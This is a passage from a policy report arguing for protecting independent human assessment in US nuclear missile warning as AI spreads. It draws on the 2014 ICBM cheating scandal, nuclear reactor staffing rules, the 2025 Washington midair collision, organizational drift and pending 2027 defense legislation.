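| March 27 | 100 | Officers investigated |
| Late March | 79 | Launch officers who cheated, or knew and did not report it |

The first figure comes from Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*, and the second from Lyle's *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*. The third comes from the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), and the last from Jacobson's *ICBM FORCE LEADERS REMOVED FROM COMMAND IN CHEATING SCANDAL* (2014). Other reports of the outcome give 82 or 91, and the published accounts do not fully explain the differences. By any of the later counts, the scandal involved a large share of the base's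 launch officers.

The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the wing's head, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. Investigators concluded that none of the commanders had taken part in the cheating or known of its specific forms. But they found that leaders had pressed young officers for high scores while tacitly condoning rule-breaking, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

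The exam's passing score was 90 percent, but commanders used scores as a main, and sometimes the only, factor in promotion. In remarks published by Air Force Global Strike Command, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James called it a "terrible irony" that officers had cheated to get 100 percent rather than to pass. After the cheating scandal broke, 472 officers across the force retook the exam and 95.6 percent passed, in line with earlier results, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. The retest excluded the suspended officers, so it cannot show how much they knew.

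A qualification floor based on this exam would probably have appeared to be met throughout. But when most officers score near 100, whether honestly or not, a commander cannot tell from the scores who needs help. The independent review also found that the tests had come to rely too much on rote memory. A warning center could easily repeat this mistake by testing whether officers can recite a checklist instead of whether they notice that a radar track is missing.

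### What the 2014 reviews changed

The Air Force's Force Improvement Program interviewed 835 people at the three missile bases and surveyed another 1,800, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). The Pentagon also ordered two broader reviews: an internal one led by Madelyn Creedon, then an assistant secretary of defense, and an independent one led by retired General Larry Welch and retired Admiral John Harvey.

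Welch and Harvey's team concluded that the forces were still doing their job, but only through long hours and personal sacrifice that they could not sustain. Leaders who saw missiles on alert and submarines on patrol had little reason to suspect the strain. The reviewers also thought that demanding perfection in trivial matters increased the risk to important ones. They wanted readiness reports to compare the number of authorized positions with the number of people qualified to do the work, and warning centers could make the same comparison without hiring anyone.

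The Air Force began recording exam results as pass or fail, which removed the reward for a perfect score. It also put more emphasis on evaluating crews in the field. According to CBRNE Central, the Pentagon added positions and planned to spend several billion dollars over five years, including on new weapon storage facilities.

The two reviews produced 175 recommendations, which the Pentagon turned into 247 actions. Seven years later, *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found continued progress but also found that the Pentagon could still improve how it monitored long-standing problems. Counting completed actions is much easier than finding out whether crews have become better at their work.

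### Missile warning units in 2026

The Space Force, which now runs the US missile warning satellites and radars, filled about 75 percent of the positions it said it needed in fiscal 2025. GAO's *Space Force* (2026) reports that the service had money for about 87 percent of the positions and filled 86 percent of the funded ones. The 25 percent shortfall covers the whole service, including satellite buyers and headquarters staff, so it doesn't measure the shortfall in warning crews.

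Combat Forces Command, which includes the missile warning units of Mission Delta 4, was 21 percent understaffed. But the command also has cyber, intelligence and other space units, so its warning squadrons could be better or worse staffed than the command as a whole. Officials said they gave priority to operational jobs, which may help the warning crews.

In March 2025, an Air Force study reduced the staffing requirement for the 5th Space Warning Squadron by 18 percent, from 154 people to 126. The lower number may be right, since a unit can have more positions than its work needs. But the change shows why a staffing floor should not be set as a percentage of requirements. If the squadron had 120 people, a hypothetical number, it would have gone from 78 percent staffed to 95 percent without gaining anyone.

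Staffing requirements can also be too low. Officials from several squadrons told GAO that their requirements were outdated because their missions had grown, though GAO did not identify these as warning squadrons. Formal studies of staffing requirements take 6 to 24 months, and the agency that does them cannot meet the demand. In 2023, Combat Forces Command estimated that it was short nearly 2,000 military personnel for its new system of rotating units through training and duty. In 2025, leaders recalculated using crew ratios and lowered the estimate to several hundred.

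Overall shortfalls will probably grow. Space Force officials calculated that 14 percent of the service's civilians had left through resignation and retirement programs, most of them too late to be counted in the 2025 figures. Leaders hope to double the number of military personnel within a decade, but a lack of instructors and training space limits how quickly recruits can qualify. The Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendation to create a consistent method for calculating how many people each unit needs.

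### The reactor floor

Before the Three Mile Island accident, US rules required only one operator at a reactor's controls and a senior operator at the plant or on call. A 1983 rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), set higher minimums. A plant with one operating reactor must have two senior operators and two operators on each shift. Two operating reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators.

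NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator* describes the reasoning behind minimum staffing as enough people to run the plant safely, "plus one more" in case something happens to one of them. The rule also requires a qualified senior operator with no other duties to directly supervise whenever a plant moves fuel in the reactor core. Warning centers could use the same wording to bar an officer who gives an independent rating from having other duties.

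Nuclear plants have sometimes broken the control-room staffing rule even when enough people were on shift. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) lists seven lapses between 1992 and 1994. At the Byron plant in Illinois, the control room had no senior operator for about 22 minutes while one reactor was at full power. The other operators did not notice until someone called asking for the person in charge. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, two senior people left by different doors, each believing the other was staying.

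The regulator took action against some plants and individual operators, and some plants added clips or bands to security cards to remind people not to leave. Most of the lapses lasted only seconds or minutes, but a warning center can have only a few minutes to assess a warning.

For some new reactor types, the NRC has replaced the fixed staffing table with a floor that the company proposes for each plant. Under the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the company must show that its minimum crew can keep the plant safe in every mode of operation. This lets the floor suit a new design, but managers can't quietly lower it later, because the company must maintain that staffing level once the NRC approves the plan, according to the eCFR.

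### One controller doing two jobs

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The control tower was staffed below its target, but had enough people on duty that night to meet federal directives. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. According to her *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the supervisor had people available to split the job.

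The controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and thought about asking for help, but didn't because a helicopter left the area. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was handling 12 aircraft. Splitting the job would have left him with the seven airplanes and given a colleague the five helicopters. An assistant was meant to watch for conflicts, but she was writing down helicopter information.

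The supervisor had worked for more than four hours, including over two as supervisor. Limits on how long controllers could work without a break did not apply to supervisors. He later said there had been no need to split the job because there was only one helicopter at a time, but at one point there had been five.

Investigators concluded that the two jobs should have been separate, and that the helicopter crew might then have received a better and earlier warning. The NTSB listed the combined job's workload as one of several causes, along with the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to act on the risk of a collision and the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet. A second controller might not have prevented the accident.

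There was a reasonable case for combining the jobs on a quiet night. Some controllers said it helped them follow the traffic because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague. The tower's procedures listed hours when the jobs should normally be separate but let the supervisor decide. In June 2024 the tower had stopped requiring a written reason for combining the jobs, and investigators could not determine why someone had combined them that day.

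In a warning center, combining jobs could also remove an independent check. If one officer reads both the satellite and radar displays, the center still has two kinds of sensor but only one person's interpretation of them.

The overloaded controller did not ask for help, and the supervisor did not see the need for it. Investigators thought complacency and a long spell at work had probably made the supervisor less alert. A fixed trigger would be safer than relying on either of them. For example, a center could require separate officers for satellite and radar data as soon as a launch might threaten North America. The second officer would already have to be in the room, because there would be no time to call someone in.

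### Do better tools justify smaller crews?

Better tools can justify smaller crews, and a fixed staffing floor can preserve unnecessary jobs. The NRC acknowledges that its old minimums could require too many or too few people at a new kind of reactor. It has already approved three operators for up to 12 small reactors. The Air Force's studies of Space Force units also found that some needed more people and others fewer, with one cyber squadron's requirement rising by 48 percent. Extra officers with nothing to do would cost money and might be less attentive.

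But the case for smaller reactor crews depends partly on time. The NRC's 2005 guidance explains that new reactors may stay safe for longer after a fault, which would give extra staff time to arrive. Missile warning software does not slow the missile, so if the software fails during an attack, only the people already on shift can help.

Suppose sensors report 20 missiles within ten minutes. With working software, an officer needs one minute to assess each, so two officers can keep up. If the software fails and each assessment takes four minutes, the 20 assessments require 80 minutes of work. Finishing them in ten minutes would take eight officers, and two officers could assess only five missiles in that time.

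Keeping eight officers on every shift for a rare failure may not be worthwhile. Officers must first determine whether the attack is real, and checking five reported missiles against the original sensor data may be enough. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers did not need to examine hundreds of tracks to find that the sensors had detected nothing. The staffing floor should therefore cover the people needed to make the key judgments without the software, plus a few more to handle messages and phone calls. It need not cover enough people to do all the software's work by hand.

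The NRC's approach also puts the burden of proof on the company that wants a smaller crew. The company must test that crew under the most difficult conditions, and NRC reviewers treat those tests as the most important evidence. Under a similar rule, a commander who wanted to cut a warning crew from five to four would have to show that four people still recognize false alarms and real launches when the software is wrong. If four did as well as five over many trials, it would be hard to justify keeping the fifth person as a way to protect judgment.

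### A floor that a warning center could use

A useful rule would list the posts on each shift and identify those that one person may not combine. It would also set the number of people assigned to the unit, not counting trainees or anyone on loan elsewhere. Qualified officers would count only if they had recently worked at the console and passed exercises without AI.

Under the NRC's "plus one more" reasoning, a radar site that needs three people to assess a launch would have four on shift. Filling the fourth post would take six more people at each site, or 36 across the six US warning radar locations. That is a small number for the armed forces, but the new officers would need experienced colleagues to train them. Transferring those colleagues from other warning units could leave those units short of staff.

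A warning center has to keep watching even when it lacks its minimum crew, whereas a reactor can shut down. The staffing rule therefore needs a procedure for when too few qualified people are available. The center could bring in someone from the next shift, pass part of its work to another site, and tell NORAD which independent ratings it can no longer provide. NORAD would then know that a report with two names on it might reflect only one person's judgment.

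## What wears human checks away, and what protects them?

Human checks wear away mainly because people see their cost every year but don't see the errors they prevent. Laws and outside inspections protect these checks better than habit or internal policy. But none of the main US and international texts on AI and nuclear weapons requires more than one person to assess a warning, and several cover only the decision to launch.

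### How safe organizations drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes organizations as working within three boundaries, beyond which they go bankrupt, give staff more work than they can do, or have an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to work. As they try small changes every day and keep the ones that save time or money, the organization moves toward an accident, although nobody has chosen to be unsafe.

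Backup safeguards hide this movement. If a system has several defenses, breaking one usually has no visible effect because the others still hold. Rasmussen concluded that such defenses are likely to decay steadily when cost pressure dominates. The risk of one person's shortcut also depends on the shortcuts other people have already taken, which that person often cannot see.

One of his examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ship's stability, its passenger numbers, the trucks' loads, the berth, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Each was trying to do one job economically, and none could see the whole operation.

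Rasmussen drew heavily on accident investigations, which cannot show how many organizations stayed safe under the same pressure. The simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift he described, but this shows only that drift follows from his assumptions. Airlines have become much safer over the decades despite intense commercial pressure, so drift is not inevitable. But airlines have outside regulators and a steady supply of incident reports, which nuclear warning mostly lacks.

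### A second analyst in the budget

Suppose a warning center spends $900,000 a year to keep a second analyst on duty around the clock, employing six people at $150,000 each. Suppose also that the second analyst lowers the yearly chance of a serious false alarm reaching national leaders from 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

A commander who cuts the post saves $4.5 million over five years and has a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of seeing no serious false alarm in that time, compared with 88 percent for a commander who keeps it. Both will probably leave the job with a clean record, so their records are very weak evidence of who made the better choice.

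With these numbers, the post is worth its cost if a serious false alarm does at least $36 million of damage on average ($900,000 / 0.025). Even a tiny chance of nuclear war would raise the average far above that. But the 2.5 percent is a guess, unlike the salaries, so an official looking for savings can easily dismiss it.

One cut can also make the next one look safe. Suppose a center faces two convincing false alarms a year, and each of its independent checks stops 90 percent of those that reach it:

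| Checks in place | Average time between false alarms that get through |
|---|---|
| Three | 500 years |
| Two | 50 years |
| One | 5 years |

A cut from three checks to two could easily go unnoticed for an entire career. Officials could then cite the years without an incident as evidence that one check is enough. Checks often share causes of error, so a center would probably start with a smaller safety margin than three independent checks would provide.

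A human check can weaken even if nobody eliminates the analyst's position. An analyst who is supposed to read the sensor data before seeing the software's answer might look at the answer first to save a minute. Usually the software is right and nothing goes wrong, so the shortcut becomes normal.

### Pressure from money and speed

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. It covers the whole department, not nuclear warning in particular. He told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and he wanted the newest commercial models available to the department within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered the department to set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Those could include a warning center's own rule that a second officer must assess each alert.

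The strategy has already influenced how US nuclear commanders describe their work. In March 2026, STRATCOM's commander, Richard Correll, cited the department's effort to build an "AI-first" workforce in a statement to Congress. He said AI was now "integral" to STRATCOM's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). He was describing the command's work in general, so the statement does not show that AI assesses missile warnings.

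A program manager who justified new software partly by the labor it would save has a reason to want the posts eliminated once it arrives. The sums involved are large. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernizing nuclear command, control, communications and early warning would cost $79 billion from 2025 to 2034. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* gives a larger figure of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years, but that figure is for nearly all US strategic nuclear forces.

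The Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress created this office in 1983 to check independently whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. Hegseth had already cut its staff from 94 to 46 in May 2025, after a review that criticized functions the law did not require. The office faces the new cut even though overall defense spending is not short. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends about $1.07 trillion, which it calls the largest annual discretionary investment in national defense in US history, after inflation.

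The value of the test office's work, like that of ODNI and the understaffed warning units, is hardest to see when nothing goes wrong. Its supporters can cite faults it found in the past, but they can't identify the ones it will miss with fewer people.

Congress adds to the pressure for speed. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains about the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes lawmakers' worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying powers they gave it. The Senate's draft NDAA restricts some officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Congress could use similar travel restrictions to make officials produce an overdue safety review.

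### The case for moving faster

Military leaders argue that adopting AI helps prevent nuclear war. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". According to FAS, he expected these tools to speed up data sharing with allies and help combine nuclear and conventional operations. He also called for research into the cascading risks AI could introduce.

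The reasoning is that an adversary is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to detect the attack quickly and respond. If Russian or Chinese leaders could understand a crisis much faster than American leaders, they might think they could act before the Americans had worked out what was happening. Delays in getting equipment can also be unsafe, as when NORAD had to go without a separate test computer before the 1979 false alarm.

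This is a good argument for better sensors, faster processing and newer equipment, but a much weaker one for having fewer people assess a warning. Two officers who rate an event in parallel might need only ten seconds more than one officer, and an adversary is unlikely to attack because of that delay. Deterrence also depends on the United States not launching by mistake. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much deterrence a faster assessment adds, so officials who want to remove a check to save time should have to show how much time the check takes.

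### Which protections last?

The main ways to protect a check differ in who can remove it and how easily:

| Protection | Example | Who can remove it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | The director always telephones a radar site | Any busy crew | New staff may never learn it |
| Policy | A command's rule requires two ratings | The official who issued it, or a successor | Often no public notice |
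| Budget line | A separate sum for a second analyst | The Pentagon can propose a cut, and Congress decides | Needs renewal every year |
| Statute | A legal minimum number of posts | Congress | Waivers, vague wording and outdated numbers |
| Outside inspection | Auditors test crews and report to Congress | Whoever controls the auditors' budget or access | Can recommend but usually not order |
| International commitment | Two governments promise human control | Either government | Very hard to verify |

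A habit can last longer than a badly written law, and an inspector can do little without a rule to inspect against. But requirements set by statute have a different status from all others under both the January 2026 strategy and the cuts to the test office, which makes statute more valuable now than it would be in a more stable period.

A legal minimum can last through changes of president and of party control in Congress, as the one for land-based missiles has. Defense acts since the late 2010s have repeatedly barred the Pentagon from spending money to reduce deployed ICBMs below 400, with exceptions for purposes such as maintenance and safety.

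The floor had strong political support. The missiles are based in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, with some silos in Nebraska and Colorado. Senators from missile states and from Utah, where the Air Force manages the missiles' maintenance, formed a coalition to defend them. The bases support local jobs, and contractors earn billions from replacing the missiles. The rule is also simple enough that anyone with access to the figures can tell whether the Pentagon has broken it.

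Second-analyst posts have none of these advantages. They are few, scattered and partly secret, and no town depends on them. Colorado's members of Congress might defend jobs at Buckley and Cheyenne Mountain, but they would have less reason to care whether each officer reached a separate judgment. Canada could be a better advocate for separate judgments because NORAD also warns the Canadian government. If an agreement between the two countries set a minimum for separate assessments, the United States would find it harder to drop the requirement quietly.

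A legal minimum can also preserve the wrong thing. The missile provisions have barred spending to lower the ICBMs' alert level too, which preserves one reason presidents may have only minutes to decide. A law that fixed the number of warning officers could become obsolete as tools improve. It would be safer for the law to require a function, such as two separate assessments, and let the military change the number of people if tests show that fewer can do the work.

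### Do the texts cover the assessment or only the launch?

Imagine software that declares an attack under way. One officer presses "accept" without checking anything, and the president then decides what to do. The launch decision is human, but the judgment behind it came from a machine. Most of the main texts would allow this:

| Text | Covers the launch decision | Covers assessments that inform it | Force |
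|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Yes | Yes, but requires only "a human" | US policy |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 defense act | Covers carrying out the president's decision | No | Statement of policy in law |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Yes | No | Political commitment |
| US–China talks, November 2026 | Probably | Unclear | Officials' accounts |
| Senate committee's 2027 text | Yes, as a ban on AI | Not in the nuclear ban | Draft |

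The Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, has the broadest wording of the five. In it, the administration promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. That clearly covers attack assessments, but the officer who pressed "accept" would also have satisfied it. The Trump administration made a very similar promise in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, as Kimball notes, so the commitment has survived a change of president.

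Section 1638 states that the use of AI must not weaken the rule that people have to take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. This wording does not cover attack assessments, which come before the decision. Although the section is law, it is a statement of policy and does not require any official to do anything by a particular date.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was narrower than US policy at the time, which also covered informing the decision. Getting China to agree to any wording was an achievement, and a short statement about launch was probably easier to negotiate than one about secret warning systems.

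Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement could cover warning assessments, but "involved" is weaker than "in control", and no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but did not specify which military tasks this covers.

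International commitments to human control can weaken too. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In 2023 the State Department put almost the same words in its first draft of a declaration on military AI for other countries to join, but the current version omits them. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 is broader, because it urges nuclear-armed states to keep all NC3 systems that use AI under human control and oversight. However, it isn't binding and doesn't define oversight.

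### The Senate's text for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act in June 2026. The draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using autonomous weapons and military AI, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of both. The Arms Control Association notes that the text does not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

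The committee's text largely follows a June bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). That bill would require reviews of weapons and of "artificial intelligence capabilities", a term that could cover warning software. But it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the bill requires no review of missile warning software.

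The bill would partly guard against drift. Before a system enters service, officials would need a plan to detect changes in its data, its surroundings and how people use it. Each approval would last three years, but it would cover any "substantially similar variant", so software could change a great deal through a series of updates that each resembled the last. The bill calls for tests of later changes, however.

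The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office describes a nuclear ban that covers only launch or detonation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's rival U.S. Senate bill (2026) comes closer to protecting human judgment in assessment. Its category of "high-consequence" AI includes uses related to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and to decision support in time-sensitive operations, though the secretary of defense would make the designations.

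None of this was law in early December 2026. The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). A Senate vote to take up the committee's bill failed on July 14, with 50 in favor and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the committee's draft. On December 4, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leaders of both chambers were preparing a final version and expected to release it within days. It was not yet public whether that version would keep the nuclear clause.

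A short rule could protect the assessment. For example, a law could require at least two qualified people at separate posts to each record their own assessment before anyone reports an attack to the president as confirmed. The officer who pressed "accept" could not satisfy this rule alone. If there was no time, the report could still go out, but it would have to include a note of which assessment was missing.

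### Making erosion visible

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could prevent drift for long, because they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary of safe work visible to the people near it. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," he wrote. For a warning center, this means measuring whether the checks still catch errors as well as whether the posts are filled.

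Fail-safe reviews are the broadest tool for protecting human checks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized nuclear use. Williams thinks AI undermines assumptions that earlier reviews could make, such as that systems behave as designed and that human judgment remains central. She also finds it unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments.

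The United States has done such reviews before. A commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reported in 1992 and is usually credited with leading the Navy to require a code from outside the submarine before a crew can launch its missiles. Congress ordered another review in the fiscal 2022 defense act. The findings of both are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well the reviewers examined the warning chain. Unlike a lock on a submarine, a crew's habit of checking sensor data may also fade after a review ends, and a review every five or ten years could miss most of that decline.

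Incident reports can reveal problems that arise between reviews. The Senate committee's text would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. In a warning center, near misses could usefully include any case in which an officer corrected the software's report before it went further. These corrections happen far more often than alarms that reach the president, so recording them could reveal a problem years earlier.

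People need a reason to report mistakes and safety problems. US pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and honest reporters get some protection from penalties. Warning officers who had to report mistakes to the commander who writes their promotion reviews would probably report fewer of them.

The number of corrections crews make is hard to interpret by itself. If crews corrected the software 40 times in one year and 10 times two years later, the software might have improved, or the crews might have stopped looking for errors. Auditors can separate these explanations by giving crews the same mix of known software errors in a simulator each year. If crews caught 80 of 100 errors at first and only 60 two years later, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the commander would know that the human check was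 weakening.

Independent auditors are less likely than commanders to make these tests easy. The FAS memo proposes testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, as they might be on a night shift. But it would have STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office lead the work, and both have reasons to adopt the software. The operational test office is more independent, but the Pentagon proposes its budget and is trying to shrink the office. GAO works for Congress, so the Pentagon cannot cut its staff, but GAO's auditors would still need clearances and access to the crews.

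More inspections do not always help, as the crowded 2013 inspection schedule of the missile wing at Minot showed. A short yearly test of whether crews catch errors would take far less time. The results could go to Congress's defense committees in classified form, since an adversary would want to know which errors crews miss. When the Pentagon proposed cutting the second analyst's position, the committees could then consider the share of errors caught alongside the salary savings.
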